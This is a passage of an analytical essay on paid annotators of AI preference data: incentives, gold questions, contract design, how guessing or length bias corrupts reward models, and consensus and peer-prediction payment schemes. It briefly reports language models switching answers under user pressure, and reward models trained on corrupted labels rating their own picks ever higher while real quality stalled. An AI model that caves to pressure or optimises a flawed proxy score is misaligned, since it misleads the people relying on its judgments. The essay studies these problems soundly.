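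Tirole also shows how a temporary lapse can do lasting damage. Workers who were careless during a period of lax management already have bad records, so they gain less by reforming. Newcomers also have little reason to be careful, because the firm's reputation, and hence their pay, is still low. If the firm dismisses only the people it has caught, it may never recover. It might have to replace the whole workforce, including the honest workers, which is practical only if the cost is reasonable. The published article gives conditions under which a group can rebuild its reputation.

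Real examples of buyers punishing a whole workforce for bad work are harder to find than one might expect from the model. The clearest one involves Kled AI, which pays people for photos, videos and other data rather than labels. In May 2026 it blocked access from all of Nigeria over what it described as widespread fraud, as Enengedi reports in *US Data Firm Blacklists Nigeria After Allegedly Paying Out Thousands of Dollars* (2026). The company said it might return if it could build better controls, but until then honest Nigerian users lose the income too.

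In annotation itself, the closest case of a buyer moving work over quality is Meta's use of Scale AI. *The Meta-Scale AI Partnership*, a blog post on casilli.fr, cites a TechCrunch report that Meta found Scale's data substandard and turned to its rivals Mercor and Surge. The account is second-hand and doesn't show how many annotators lost tasks.

Google's dealings with Scale AI are probably not another example. According to internal documents that Inc. obtained and Futurism described, contributors flooded a project to train Google's AI with gibberish, false information and chatbot text between March 2023 and April 2024, and Scale still paid many of them. Scale disputed the story, saying in a statement quoted in ArnoldIT's *AI Management* (2025) that it had safeguards to remove spam before anything reached customers. Google did later plan to leave Scale, but Sacra's *Meta's Scale stake triggers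 customer exodus* attributes this to Meta's purchase of 49 per cent of the company. Google didn't want a rival's partner to see its unreleased products. The careful annotators on Google's projects could have lost their work whatever the quality of their labels.

Other mass closures show the same vulnerability, but they don't show that quality was the cause. Gold reports that Remotasks, a Scale AI subsidiary, cut off workers in Nigeria, Kenya and Pakistan in March 2024. Okinyi (2024), in *Impact of Remotasks' Closure on Kenyan Workers*, reports that thousands of accounts were closed in African countries. Annotators can evidently lose their work together because of where they live. They have less reason to protect a shared reputation if they think buyers will leave anyway because of price, secrecy or politics.

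A group with some control over its own work can do more to protect its reputation. In *Laying the Groundwork for a Worker-Centric Peer Economy*, Alkhatib, Cranshaw and Monroy-Hernandez studied an organisation that finds jobs for house cleaners. It sometimes read customers' praise and complaints aloud to the whole group, without names, so that everyone could learn from them. It usually drew lots for new jobs, but workers who volunteered to make the coffee or sweep the common room could move ahead in the queue. The organisation could offer this selective incentive for helping the group because it controlled who got the next job, whereas on an annotation platform the company controls that.

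### Shared batches

Annotators would have a more immediate interest in one another's care if a buyer accepted or rejected their work as a single batch. Suppose five of them contribute equally to a large batch, and each earns $100 if the buyer accepts it and nothing otherwise. The buyer checks 50 labels at random and rejects the batch if more than five are wrong. A careful annotator gets 5 per cent of labels wrong, and one who guesses gets 50 per cent wrong.

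If all five are careful, the batch passes about 96 per cent of the time. If one of them guesses, the overall error rate rises to 14 per cent and the batch passes only 28 per cent of the time. Guessing costs the guesser about $68 in expected pay, so an annotator whose four colleagues are careful would be careful too, even if that took $20 worth of effort. In Olson's terms, the team is an intermediate group, because no member could get the batch accepted alone but one member's carelessness noticeably hurts the others. With 100 annotators in the batch, a single guesser lowers the chance of acceptance by less than two percentage points and loses less than $2. This larger team is a latent group, for which the theory does predict careless work.

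In this example, distrust matters even in the small team. If two of the other four annotators guess, the batch will almost certainly fail, so an annotator who expects this gains less than $2 in expected pay by being careful. Annotators would therefore work carefully if they trusted the others, but not otherwise.

The arrangement would therefore suit the conjecture well, but the projects described earlier don't use it. HelpSteer3-Preference and Reward Lightning, for example, discard particular labels or one annotator's data without penalising colleagues. These are research data sets, and commercial contracts may differ. If a client rejects a delivery, the supplier could pass the loss on to everyone who worked on it, or could absorb the loss and dismiss the people responsible. The annotators would share a batch, as in the example, only if the supplier passed the loss on to all of them.

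### Pay and rules

Annotators' most straightforward common good is better pay and fairer rules. Suppliers generally set terms for many workers at once, and SOMO criticises the terms that big technology companies impose on data workers around the world. The Pulitzer Center describes how companies cut pay, suspended accounts and ended programmes on which Venezuelan annotators depended. The researcher Julian Posada told the Center that the platforms "make the rules of the game". If a campaign won a higher rate or a right of appeal against suspensions, annotators who had stayed out of it would usually benefit too.

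The group that shares a common good may be smaller than the whole workforce. The supplier for *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* set its hourly rates by country and level of education, so a pay rise for graduates in Brazil needn't help annotators in France. But that smaller group can still be large enough to be what Olson calls a latent group.

The contribution here, though, is time spent campaigning, not careful labelling. Olson's theory predicts that too few annotators will campaign, which means less collective resistance, whereas the conjecture predicts more. If annotators organised a slowdown and withheld careful work to put pressure on a company, the free-riders would be those who kept labelling carefully for full pay.

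### Which goods fit the theory

| Possible common good | Who shares it | What one annotator's care changes | Fit with Olson's conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A paid-for data set | The buyer, and anyone it lets in | The quality of the buyer's data | None, because the annotators don't share the benefit |
| A safer model | The public | Almost nothing for the annotator | Good, but the group is the public |
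| Reputation with buyers | The supplier's whole workforce | Almost nothing, if the workforce is large | Good, except where the supplier can identify and punish careless individuals |
| A shared batch | The team that produced it | A lot in a small team, little in a large one | Good for large teams, where suppliers use such batches |
| Fair pay and rules | Everyone on the same terms | Nothing, because the contribution is campaigning | Good for campaigns, but not for labelling |

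When annotators are paid per task, the data set is not a common good for them, but they still share an interest in future work, in any batch that is accepted or rejected as a whole, and in the terms they work under. The first premise is therefore too broad. It is easier to defend the narrower claim that careful labelling supports a reputation, and sometimes a batch, on which other annotators also depend. Even then, pay that depends on passing individual checks gives each annotator a private reason to be careful, so a buyer who receives careless labels should look at the pay and the checks before blaming a failure of collective action.

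## Low effort by paid annotators and its effect on the trained model

If a buyer pays 10 cents for each preference label and checks none of them, an annotator who spends 90 seconds on each label earns $4 an hour, while one who clicks at random every ten seconds earns $36. An annotator would gain just as much by guessing if the buyer had hired no one else, so this is shirking rather than free-riding. It probably explains most careless labelling in paid work.

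### Shirking and selective incentives

Olson's argument depends on F_i, the fraction of the benefit that each member receives. For a data set that the buyer owns, a paid annotator's fraction is always zero, so the size of the workforce makes no difference.

If bonuses for passing gold questions reduce carelessness, that is no evidence that annotators have a collective-action problem, because paying for careful work should have the same effect without one. Such a bonus is a selective incentive by Olson's definition, like the sickness benefits of the Amalgamated Society of Engineers. But the union needed those benefits because workers would have enjoyed its higher wages without joining, whereas an annotator who guesses doesn't benefit from anyone else's careful labels. The buyer is simply paying for care, like a householder who holds back money until the roof stops leaking.

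If a buyer hires more annotators but keeps individual pay and checks the same, shirking should stay at the same level, but free-riding should get worse because each annotator's share of any common benefit shrinks. Both can occur together, for example in a large team whose batch the buyer accepts or rejects as a whole.

### A model with one buyer and one annotator

Economists call this a principal–agent problem, in which a principal pays an agent whose effort it cannot see. Liu, Wang and colleagues apply the standard model to preference labels, with only one annotator.

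The buyer first announces how it will pay. The annotator then chooses η, the share of items to treat with care, and guesses on the rest. The annotator's satisfaction is

G(w) − E(η),

where w is the payment, G(w) is what the money is worth to the annotator, and E(η) is the cost of the effort. Each further step in care costs at least as much effort as the one before. The annotator also dislikes risk, and would rather have $10 for certain than toss a coin for $20. The buyer gains μ(η) − w, where μ(η) is the value of the labels. It can't see η, so it checks n items and pays according to the results. If the offer is too poor, the annotator turns it down.

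Each checked item passes with probability

(1 + cη)/2,

where c measures how much the check reveals about care. For a gold question that a careful annotator always gets right, c is 1. When an expert labels the same item, c is the average of 4(p − ½)(p_e − ½), where p and p_e are the chances that a careful annotator and the expert choose answer 1. If both chances are 0.9, c is 0.64. On close calls, where both are 0.6, it is only 0.04.

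A buyer who could see how carefully an annotator works would pay just enough to make the desired level of care worthwhile for the annotator. Liu, Wang and colleagues measure how far a buyer who relies on checks falls short of that ideal.

### Why annotators can stay just above the pass mark

Under an all-or-nothing contract, the annotator gets a base sum, plus a bonus for passing enough checks. A modest number of checks should be enough if the annotator's habits are fixed, because the chance of misjudging them shrinks exponentially as the number of checks grows. But an annotator who knows the pass mark can change those habits.

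Suppose the buyer uses 100 gold questions and pays a $20 bonus for at least 85 right answers. The annotator gets every question right when careful and half of them right when guessing. An annotator who is careful on 90 per cent of items (η = 0.9) expects 95 right answers and is almost sure of the bonus. Cutting η to 0.8 still leaves a 96 per cent chance of the bonus, so the annotator loses 80 cents in expected pay and saves the effort on a tenth of the items. Cutting η further to 0.75 lowers the chance to 82 per cent and expected pay by another $2.80, so the annotator might well stop at 0.8.

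Now suppose the buyer uses 1,000 gold questions and keeps the pass mark at 85 per cent. An annotator with η at 0.75 passes about 99 per cent of the time, so the cut in effort that was risky before now carries almost no risk. A more precise test lets the annotator work closer to the mark with little chance of failing. The buyer can raise the mark to restore the old level of care, but the annotator will again settle just above it, where some doubt about the result remains. Because annotators dislike that doubt, the buyer has to pay them extra to accept it.

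Liu, Wang and colleagues prove that, for this reason, the buyer's loss shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(n log n). Liu, Cai and colleagues reach the same rate for a wider class of tests.

A linear contract, which pays a little more for every check passed, does better than an all-or-nothing one. It has no pass mark, so even a small drop in care lowers the annotator's expected pay. The buyer's loss shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of checks, and no contract has a faster rate. If these rates held exactly, going from 100 to 400 checks would cut the loss to a quarter under a linear contract but only to 44 per cent under an all-or-nothing one. The all-or-nothing contract would need about 1,060 checks to reach a quarter.

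This ranking depends on annotators being able to adjust their care by small amounts. Frick and colleagues earlier found that all-or-nothing contracts are best when the agent has only a few levels of effort to choose from, because the agent then can't move towards the threshold in small steps. Liu, Wang and colleagues consider small adjustments more realistic, which seems right for someone who labels hundreds of items a week.

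Linear pay has its own difficulty when checks reveal little. For an annotator who doesn't mind risk, the gap in pay between passing no checks and passing all of them should be

2E′(η)/c,

where E′(η) is the effort cost of a small increase in care. Suppose that raising η from 0.80 to 0.81 costs 10 cents' worth of effort, so that E′ is $10. With c at 0.64, pay has to vary by about $31. With c at 0.04, it has to vary by $500, which few buyers would offer for a batch of labels. An annotator who always guesses also passes half the checks, and so collects half of the variable pay unless the buyer lowers the base to make up for it.

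### Gold questions and bonuses in experiments

Liu, Cai and colleagues tested gold questions on 90 people from Prolific, a website where researchers pay people to take part in studies. Each person saw nine pairs of answers and chose the safer answer in each. The team measured accuracy on seven pairs where the safer answer was fairly clear, and used the other two as gold questions. For 45 people, the gold questions looked like the rest, while for the other 45 the same two pairs contained an instruction, such as to select the second answer to get the bonus. People who got both gold questions right earned a bonus worth half their base pay.

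| Gold questions | Accuracy on other pairs, passed both | Accuracy on other pairs, failed at least one | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looked like the other pairs | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Contained an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

The disguised questions separated careful from careless people somewhat better, as the researchers expected. But with 45 people in each half of the experiment and seven pairs per person, chance could easily produce a four-point difference between the two gaps. Everyone also had the same chance of a bonus, so the experiment shows only that gold questions help to sort annotators, not that bonuses make them more careful.

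Two gold questions are a weak test, because someone who guesses throughout passes both a quarter of the time. If careful people always got the other pairs right, the accuracy of annotators who failed the disguised questions would mean they had attended to about 62 per cent of the items. Dismissing them would remove a good deal of honest work. Liu, Cai and colleagues recommend between a few tens and about a hundred gold questions.

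Nobody's pay in the experiment depended on anyone else's answers, so there was no team bonus to free-ride on. Some participants were still less accurate than others even on clear questions, as we would expect if people can be careless without being part of a group.

An older experiment comes closer to testing whether pay changes effort. In *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help*, Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues (2021) hired people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, to draw boxes around faces in 140 photographs, each with 1 to 14 faces. The researchers scored the boxes from 0 to 100 by how closely they matched the correct ones, and kept average pay at about 4 cents a face under every pay scheme.

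In the basic version, workers earned 16 cents for a photograph with up to seven faces and 44 cents for one with more. They scored 73.7 on average. In another version, the researchers promised only 4 cents per photograph and paid the rest afterwards as a bonus for correctly marked faces. This is close to the linear contract that does best in theory, but the score fell to 59.5. Hettiachchi and colleagues suspect that workers didn't want to do extra work without a guarantee of payment, even for a client with a 99 per cent approval rate. In the principal–agent model, the annotator never doubts that the buyer will pay, but real annotators may, particularly for preference labels, where they often can't prove that their answer was right.

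Feedback raised workers' scores more than money did. Workers scored 75.5 when they saw the correct boxes right after a gold question, along with a warning that poor results could exclude them from future tasks. With a bonus instead of the warning, workers scored 74.7, which was not significantly different. The best version, which reached 79.3, combined feedback with a running score, two levels of bonus, extra gold questions for people who did badly, and exclusion after repeated failures, so we can't tell which change helped. Many workers left after meeting the checks, and some of the gain may have come from better workers staying.

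### Pay per item and pay per hour

An hourly wage removes the reward for rushing, because an annotator who guesses every ten seconds earns no more than one who reads both answers. It doesn't reward attention either, so the buyer still needs to check the work. Hettiachchi and colleagues point out that a supplier that charges by the hour may also set productivity quotas, which renew the pressure to rush. Brazilians who classified posts for Meta had such a quota, of 40 posts an hour.

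Higher pay doesn't consistently improve the quality of crowdwork. In the research that Hettiachchi and colleagues review, early experiments found no improvement, but later ones found some on tasks where more time or effort could produce a better result. Extra effort probably makes little difference when labelling a clear-cut item, but more when comparing two long answers.

In *A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks* (2025), IBM researchers Rosenthal, Hanafi and colleagues followed two groups of annotators for about a year. Seven annotators inside the company were paid by the hour, while 40 from an outside firm were paid for each conversation that reviewers accepted. Both groups held conversations with an AI system that answers questions from documents, found the relevant passages, and corrected the system's answers. The researchers wanted long, difficult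 conversations that would test such systems.

| Average per conversation | Outside, pilot | In-house, pilot | Outside, main task | In-house, main task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with answers | 4.0 | 3.7 | 4.2 | 7.6 |
| Answers the annotator edited | 1.1 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 7.0 |
| Different relevant passages | 4.5 | 4.0 | 7.3 | 17.1 |

In the main task, reviewers accepted 87 per cent of the in-house conversations and 69 per cent of the outside ones, even though the outside firm had already rejected 309 of its annotators' 800 conversations. However, the in-house annotators reviewed both groups' conversations and may have favoured their own style.

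The times annotators reported fit an explanation based on pay. In-house annotators spent 60 to 75 minutes on a conversation, and outside annotators spent 30 to 45. At the midpoints of these ranges, both groups completed a little under seven questions an hour, but the outside annotators stopped sooner. This is what one would expect if short and long conversations earn the same fee.

The pilot suggests that pay was not the main cause of the gap, because the two groups' conversations were much alike then and Rosenthal and colleagues don't mention any later change in how they paid either group. The researchers gave feedback between the pilot and the main task. In-house annotators met them and could ask questions, whereas the outside group got its instructions through an intermediary. Rosenthal and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to this difference, though they accept that pay may have contributed.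 Piece rates could also have begun to matter only when the researchers asked for harder conversations, which took longer to write. Most of the in-house annotators were also over 60 and had more experience. The study is therefore weak evidence about the effect of hourly pay, and weaker still for preference labels, which are much quicker to produce.

### What guessing does to a label

Let p be the chance that a careful annotator picks the better answer, meaning the one that most careful people would choose. An annotator who is careful with a share η of the items and guesses on the rest picks it with probability

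ηp + (1 − η)/2.

If η is 0.7 and p is 0.8, the probability is 0.56 + 0.15 = 0.71. Guessing on three items in ten therefore lowers the chance of a right answer from 80 to 71 per cent.

The buyer can make up for this with more labels. Let q stand for the lower probability, here 0.71. To estimate p as precisely as before, the buyer needs

q(1 − q) / (η² × p(1 − p))

times as many labels. When p is close to 0.5, this is about 1/η², or roughly twice as many for η = 0.7. When p is 0.8, it is about 2.6 times as many. Majority votes give a similar result. The majority of three fully careful annotators picks the better answer 90 per cent of the time. If all three guess on 30 per cent of the items, the figure drops to 80 per cent, and it takes seven such annotators to bring it back to 89.

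Random guesses favour neither answer, so they shrink the better answer's lead but don't reverse it. In the Bradley–Terry model, if guessing lowers the preference for the better answer from 80 to 71 per cent, that answer's lead falls by about a third, from 1.39 points to 0.90. With enough labels, a buyer who knows η can recover the original 80 per cent.

### Errors that annotators share

Some annotators who want to save effort may always choose the longer answer instead of clicking at random, which also takes no reading but looks less plausible. Suppose 30 per cent of annotators do this and the rest are careful, choosing the better answer with probability p = 0.8. The better answer then gets 86 per cent of labels when it is the longer one, but only 56 per cent when it is shorter. When two answers are equally good, 65 per cent of labels favour the longer one, so a reward model trained on them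 learns to score it about 0.6 points higher.

Collecting more labels doesn't correct this error, because the new labels contain it too. If 40 per cent of annotators always choose the longer answer and the rest choose the better one 80 per cent of the time, a better but shorter answer gets only 48 per cent of the labels. Adding annotators then makes it more likely that the majority will be wrong.

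Copying from a chatbot has the same effect if many annotators use the same one. The cases of the Brazilians who used ChatGPT under their quota and the contractors reportedly dismissed for using AI tools suggest that copying happens, but don't show how often. A buyer would find its frequency hard to measure because the usual checks work badly against copying. A chatbot given the same two answers twice will often pick the same one, so an annotator who copies from it passes a self-consistency check. Two annotators who copy from the same chatbot will also tend to agree with each other.

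Gold questions may not help much either. Liu, Cai and colleagues choose theirs from pairs on which a reward model is very confident. On most of their six data sets, the model matched the existing labels on more than 90 per cent of its most confident tenth of pairs. Such pairs are clear enough to test people fairly, but they are also the ones a chatbot is most likely to get right. An annotator who copies a chatbot's answers would then look better than one who reads every pair and sometimes makes mistakes.

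Some buyers ask annotators to explain each choice, as in HelpSteer3-Preference. But an annotator can have a chatbot write the explanation, and even people's own explanations are poor evidence of attention. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people on Prolific choose between pairs of AI answers and then justify their choices. In 200 cases, the justification page secretly swapped in the answer the person had rejected. People noticed only 9 per cent of these swaps. When they didn't notice, their justifications were about as long as genuine ones and took about as much time to write. Wu concludes that people partly construct their preferences when asked for them. Some participants may just have been careless, but a buyer couldn't tell which ones from their justifications.

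Wu also asked 15 language models to choose between pairs of answers, after which a user pressed them to prefer the other answer. Among the 13 models with reliable results, the median model switched 91 per cent of the time. A chatbot may therefore simply agree when an annotator asks it to confirm a hasty first choice.

### From noisy labels to trained models

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 1.4 per cent of the labels are noisy in PKU-SafeRLHF, 3.6 per cent in HelpSteer, 39 per cent in HH-RLHF and 48 per cent in SHP. Carelessness alone can't explain this range, since some data sets contain many more close calls than others. The low estimate for PKU-SafeRLHF is also hard to reconcile with the finding by Liu, Wang and colleagues that preferences in their PKU data were mostly near an even split.

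Experiments that corrupt labels on purpose are more informative, because the researchers know how much noise they added. Some researchers replace labels with random ones, and others swap the preferred and rejected answers. A random label is right half the time, so guessing on 30 per cent of items does about as much damage as swapping the labels on 15 per cent.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports on reward models that were trained on partly random labels and then tested on RewardBench, a set of answer pairs on which random guessing would be right half the time.

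| Share of random labels | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0% | 84.3% |
| 25% | 80.4% |
| 50% | 75.7% |
| 75% | 72.2% |
| 100% | 53.2% |

Even when three labels in four were random, the models on average kept most of their advantage over chance. But their accuracy was 74 per cent on safety questions and only 55 per cent on the harder chat questions. Careless annotators are therefore a bigger problem for buyers who want to improve a model's handling of difficult requests than for those who want it to recognise obvious harm.

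Bad labels can also damage a reward model without reducing its accuracy much. Wu trained reward models with 86 million and 2 billion parameters on HH-RLHF, with up to half of the labels swapped. With 10 per cent swapped, accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, but the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers shrank much faster. The gap halved with about 16 per cent of labels swapped for the smaller model and 33 per cent for the larger one. Because a random guess is wrong half the time, annotators would produce that many wrong labels by guessing on about one item in three and two items in three, respectively. The original HH-RLHF labels were already noisy, so the starting point was some way below perfect care.

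As the labels got worse, the correlation between the smaller model's scores and answer length also rose, from 0.16 to 0.39. Random errors average out when many people label the same pair, but a reward model that learns from one label per pair has to generalise from a weakened signal and may rely on superficial features such as length.

It also matters which labels are wrong. Wu swapped 30 per cent of the labels, either on the clearest pairs or on the closest ones. Swapping labels on the clearest pairs reversed 23 per cent of the smaller model's preferences, and swapping them on the closest pairs reversed 40 per cent. Annotators who save effort probably do so on the comparisons that take the most thought, so their errors may fall where they do the most harm. But guessing on close pairs should do less damage than Wu's swaps did, because a guess is wrong only half the time and Wu reversed every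 label in the chosen group.

To test the effect on a model's answers, Wu generated 64 answers to each of 200 prompts and used each reward model to pick the best from groups of different sizes. The reward model trained on the original labels then scored the picks. The more labels Wu had swapped, the less the picks improved on a random choice, and at 50 per cent the improvement disappeared. But the scores that the models trained on swapped labels gave their own picks kept rising as the groups grew, so a developer who watched only those scores would have seen steady progress.

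Noisy labels also visibly worsen a model trained on them directly, without a reward model. In *Learning Where It Matters*, Cho, Kim and Kim (2026) used one such method, SimPO, to train Mistral-7B, a small open model, on preference pairs. The model's length-adjusted win rate against a reference model, as scored by an AI judge, was 32.1 per cent with the original labels and 25.1 per cent with a fifth of them flipped at random. The paper's own training method, which gives less weight to unstable pairs, did better in both cases but lost about as much, falling from 35.7 to 27.8 per cent.

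Cho and colleagues also flipped labels according to the length of the answers, so that the errors consistently favoured shorter ones. When they flipped 20 per cent or more of the labels this way, Dr. DPO, a method meant to withstand noisy labels, did worse than the ordinary method it is based on. Methods that protect against random errors may therefore fail when the errors come from a habit that many annotators share.

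A developer can also try to identify careless annotators after collecting the labels. In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) use everyone's labels to estimate the likely true preference for each pair, then estimate how often each annotator matches it. They recalculate the preferences with more weight on the accurate annotators and repeat the process. In a data set with 227 annotators, the average reliability score was 0.65 and most scores were between 0.5 and 0.8. Annotators could choose either response or a tie, so a score of 0.33 would be no better than chance. The lowest scores mostly belonged to people who had labelled too few items for a sound estimate.

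Training on the reweighted labels improved 32 of the 36 results that Huang and colleagues report, some by a lot. Llama-3-8B trained with DPO, another method that uses preference pairs directly, rose from 43.7 to 46.6 per cent on Arena Hard. Qwen2.5-7B fell from 78.2 to 77.1 per cent on the same test. The reweighting method assumes that each pair has one underlying preference, so it can give a low reliability score to an annotator who never guessed but whose honest taste differs from the majority's.

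## Consensus labelling, where one annotator's reward depends on the others

A buyer who suspects some annotators of guessing can collect several labels for each item and combine them. One annotator's care then affects how useful the others' labels are and, under some pay rules, how much the others earn. Distrust between annotators matters most under those pay rules.

### How much a majority vote gains

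If three annotators label an item independently and each is right 80 per cent of the time, all three are right 51.2 per cent of the time (0.8³) and exactly two are right 38.4 per cent of the time (3 × 0.8² × 0.2). The majority is therefore right 89.6 per cent of the time, or 94.2 per cent with five such annotators.

Now suppose one of the three annotators guesses. The two careful annotators are both right 64 per cent of the time, and the guess then makes no difference. They disagree 32 per cent of the time, and the guess then decides the majority label and is right half the time. The majority is therefore right 80 per cent of the time, the same as one careful annotator working alone. If two of the three guess, the majority is right only 65 per cent of the time. The buyer would then do better to use only the careful annotator's label, but it doesn't know which label that is.

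A method that Dawid and Skene published in 1979 alternates between estimating the right answers and estimating each annotator's accuracy, as Huang, Zong and colleagues' reweighting of preference labels does. As Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, the method estimates an annotator's errors separately for each right answer, so it can allow for someone who often labels harmless text as harmful but rarely makes the opposite mistake.

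If two annotators out of five guess and the other three are careful, a plain majority is right 82.4 per cent of the time. Ignoring the two guessers raises this to 89.6 per cent. But with one guesser out of three, ignoring the guess gains nothing, because the buyer still has to toss a coin whenever the two careful annotators disagree. Weighting stops careless votes from doing harm, but it can't add the accuracy that careful votes would have provided.

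Weighting can also go wrong if the careless annotators agree with one another, because the method may treat their agreement as accuracy. Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016), in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, describe an extreme case. If fewer than half the raters are reliable, the others could submit ratings with exactly the same pattern as the reliable ones but attached to different items. Nobody could then tell from the ratings alone which group was honest, but a few ratings by the manager are enough to tell the groups apart. Steinhardt and colleagues prove that, when there are as many items as raters, the amount of work required of the manager and of each rater doesn't have to grow with the crowd. However, halving the proportion of reliable raters raises their bound on the work per rater eightfold. They also assume that reliable raters rank the items roughly as the manager does,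 which may not hold for preferences.

### Committees whose members care about the verdict

People might take less care over an item because they know others will judge it too. Economists have studied this in juries. In Mukhopadhaya's 2003 model, which Bag, Levine and Spencer (2005) reassess in *A Note on: Jury Size and the Free Rider Problem*, every juror wants the right verdict but must make an effort to learn whether the defendant is guilty. A larger jury can then reach the right verdict less often than a smaller one. This contradicts the Condorcet jury theorem, which holds that majority votes become more accurate as the number of independent voters grows, provided each voter is right more often than not.

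Suppose the right verdict is worth $1 to each juror. Paying attention takes 5 cents' worth of effort and raises a juror's accuracy from 50 to 80 per cent. The jurors vote separately, so one juror's vote matters only if the others split evenly. In a jury of three, if two jurors pay attention, they split 32 per cent of the time. Paying attention makes the third juror right 30 percentage points more often, so it raises the chance of a right verdict by 9.6 points, which is worth 9.6 cents to that juror. All three therefore pay attention, and the jury is right 89.6 per cent of the time.

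If ten members of an 11-person jury all paid attention, they would split evenly only 2.6 per cent of the time, so attention would be worth less than a cent to the eleventh. If all 11 behave alike, each ends up paying attention about 46 per cent of the time, the rate at which attention is worth exactly what it costs. The jury is then right only 83 per cent of the time.

This example follows *Secret ballots and costly information gathering* (Guha, 2016), which studies jurors who don't pool what they know, as in ancient Athens and present-day Brazil. Guha finds that small panels work better if inattentive jurors are as likely to be right as wrong and if identical jurors behave alike. Annotators who label the same item separately are more like these jurors than like a jury that deliberates.

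The result depends on jurors behaving alike. Suppose instead that the 11 jurors pool what they have learned, and that three pay attention while the other eight rely on them. If one of the three stopped, accuracy would fall to 80 per cent, so each has a reason to continue. The other eight have no reason to start, because a fourth opinion can only create ties. The jury is right 89.6 per cent of the time however many idle members it has. Bag and colleagues find more generally that when jurors settle into different roles, accuracy rises to a maximum at a certain jury size and then stays there.

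These jurors free-ride in Olson's sense, because the right verdict benefits all of them, including those who didn't listen. But a paid annotator who doesn't care whether the majority label is right gains nothing from casting the deciding vote, so the size of the panel makes no difference to them.

The model better fits volunteers who want a good data set, such as those whose rankings OpenAssistant merged. Even volunteers may free-ride less than theory suggests. Rating a trading partner on eBay takes time and mostly helps strangers, but users left feedback on more than half the transactions in a large sample from 1999 (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004, *Eliciting Informative Feedback*).

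### When pay depends on agreement

Agreement payment gives annotators who are indifferent to the verdict a reason to care what the others do. Suppose two annotators label the same item, and each earns 10 cents if their labels match. Working carefully costs 2 cents' worth of effort and raises an annotator's accuracy from 50 to 90 per cent. If both work, they match 82 per cent of the time, because both are right 81 per cent of the time and both are wrong 1 per cent of the time. If either of them guesses, they match half the time. After subtracting the cost of effort, an annotator can expect to earn:

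| | The peer works | The peer guesses |
|---|---|---|
| The annotator works | 6.2 cents | 3 cents |
| The annotator guesses | 5 cents | 5 cents |

Effort raises the chance of a match by 32 points if the peer works, which is worth 3.2 cents, and by nothing if the peer guesses. An annotator who thinks the peer works with probability p therefore gains

3.2p − 2

cents from working. This is positive only if p is above 62.5 per cent.

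Two annotators with the same skill and pay can thus behave differently only because they expect different things of their colleagues. An annotator will work if she believes that seven colleagues in ten are careful, but guess if she believes that only half are. These expectations can also be self-fulfilling. If everyone learns that 55 per cent of annotators work, those who work have reason to stop, whereas if the figure is 70 per cent, those who guess have reason to start working.

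Here peer distrust can make feedback less reliable, as the conjecture predicts, but through a different mechanism from Olson's. In Olson's latent group, a member is better off not contributing whatever the others do, so trusting them doesn't change the member's best choice. Under agreement payment, an annotator is better off working if the others work, which makes this a coordination game. Annotators don't have to be compelled to work, but they need enough confidence that their peers are working. The buyer also created the problem by choosing this pay rule, and can choose a different one.

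An annotator's reward on a gold question doesn't depend on the peer. If the annotator earns 10 cents for giving the known answer, and effort raises the chance of doing so from 50 to 90 per cent, effort is worth 4 cents, twice what it costs. A buyer doesn't know the answer to most items, but it can pay for agreement on those and mix in disguised gold questions. If a fifth of the items are gold questions, effort is worth 0.8 + 2.56p cents per item, and annotators work if p is above 47 per cent. If half are gold questions, effort covers its cost even for an annotator who trusts nobody.

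Agreement payment also loses its force quickly as items get harder. If a careful annotator is right with probability a, effort raises the chance of matching a careful peer by

(2a − 1)² / 2.

Effort raises the chance of a match by 32 percentage points when a is 0.9, but by only 8 when a is 0.7. At 10 cents per match, those 8 points are worth 0.8 cents, so even annotators who trusted one another completely would not work. The buyer would have to pay more than 25 cents per match to make effort worthwhile. On a gold question of the same difficulty, effort would still raise the chance of a bonus by 20 points.

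The effect of isolation is less straightforward than the conjecture suggests. Two annotators who can talk may encourage each other to work, but they can also agree always to choose the first answer. They match every time and earn 10 cents each for no effort, compared with 6.2 cents for honest work. This kind of trust is worse for the buyer than distrust, and keeping annotators apart makes such an agreement harder to arrange.

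A chatbot lets annotators coordinate without talking to each other. Suppose copying from one costs nothing and the chatbot is right 80 per cent of the time, with errors unrelated to those of the annotators. An annotator who copies from it matches a careful peer 74 per cent of the time and earns 7.4 cents, which beats working even if every peer works. If the peers copy from the same chatbot, the annotator matches them even more often.

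### Payments that reward more than agreement

Miller and colleagues proposed peer prediction, a method that compares people's reports but does not pay them simply for agreeing. In their example, customers review products, half of which are good and give 85 per cent of customers a good experience, while the other half are poor and do so for 45 per cent. A customer who has a bad experience learns that the product is more likely to be poor, but should still expect the next reviewer to report a good experience with 54 per cent probability. If the website paid for matching the next review, this customer could expect to earn more by falsely reporting a good experience.

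Under peer prediction, the website treats each review as a forecast of the next one. It calculates a 46 per cent chance that a bad report will be followed by another bad one, and a 71 per cent chance that a good report will be followed by another good one. When the next report arrives, the website scores the earlier reviewer by the logarithm of the probability it had given to that result. The customer with the bad experience can expect −0.69 points for reporting it honestly and −0.75 for claiming a good one, so honesty gives the better expected score. The website can add a constant to keep payments positive, and can scale them up to cover the effort of a careful review. The customer doesn't have to calculate anything, but has to trust the website to do it properly.

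The customer must also expect the next reviewer to be honest. If everybody reports a good experience regardless of what happened, each reviewer scores −0.34, compared with an average of about −0.63 if everybody is honest. The false reports are an equilibrium, because no reviewer can score higher by being the only honest one. Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett (2016), in *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal*, point out that truth-telling typically isn't the method's most rewarding equilibrium.

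The website also has to know the probabilities in advance. Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, avoids this by asking people both to answer and to predict how others will answer. An answer scores highly if it is more common than the group predicted.

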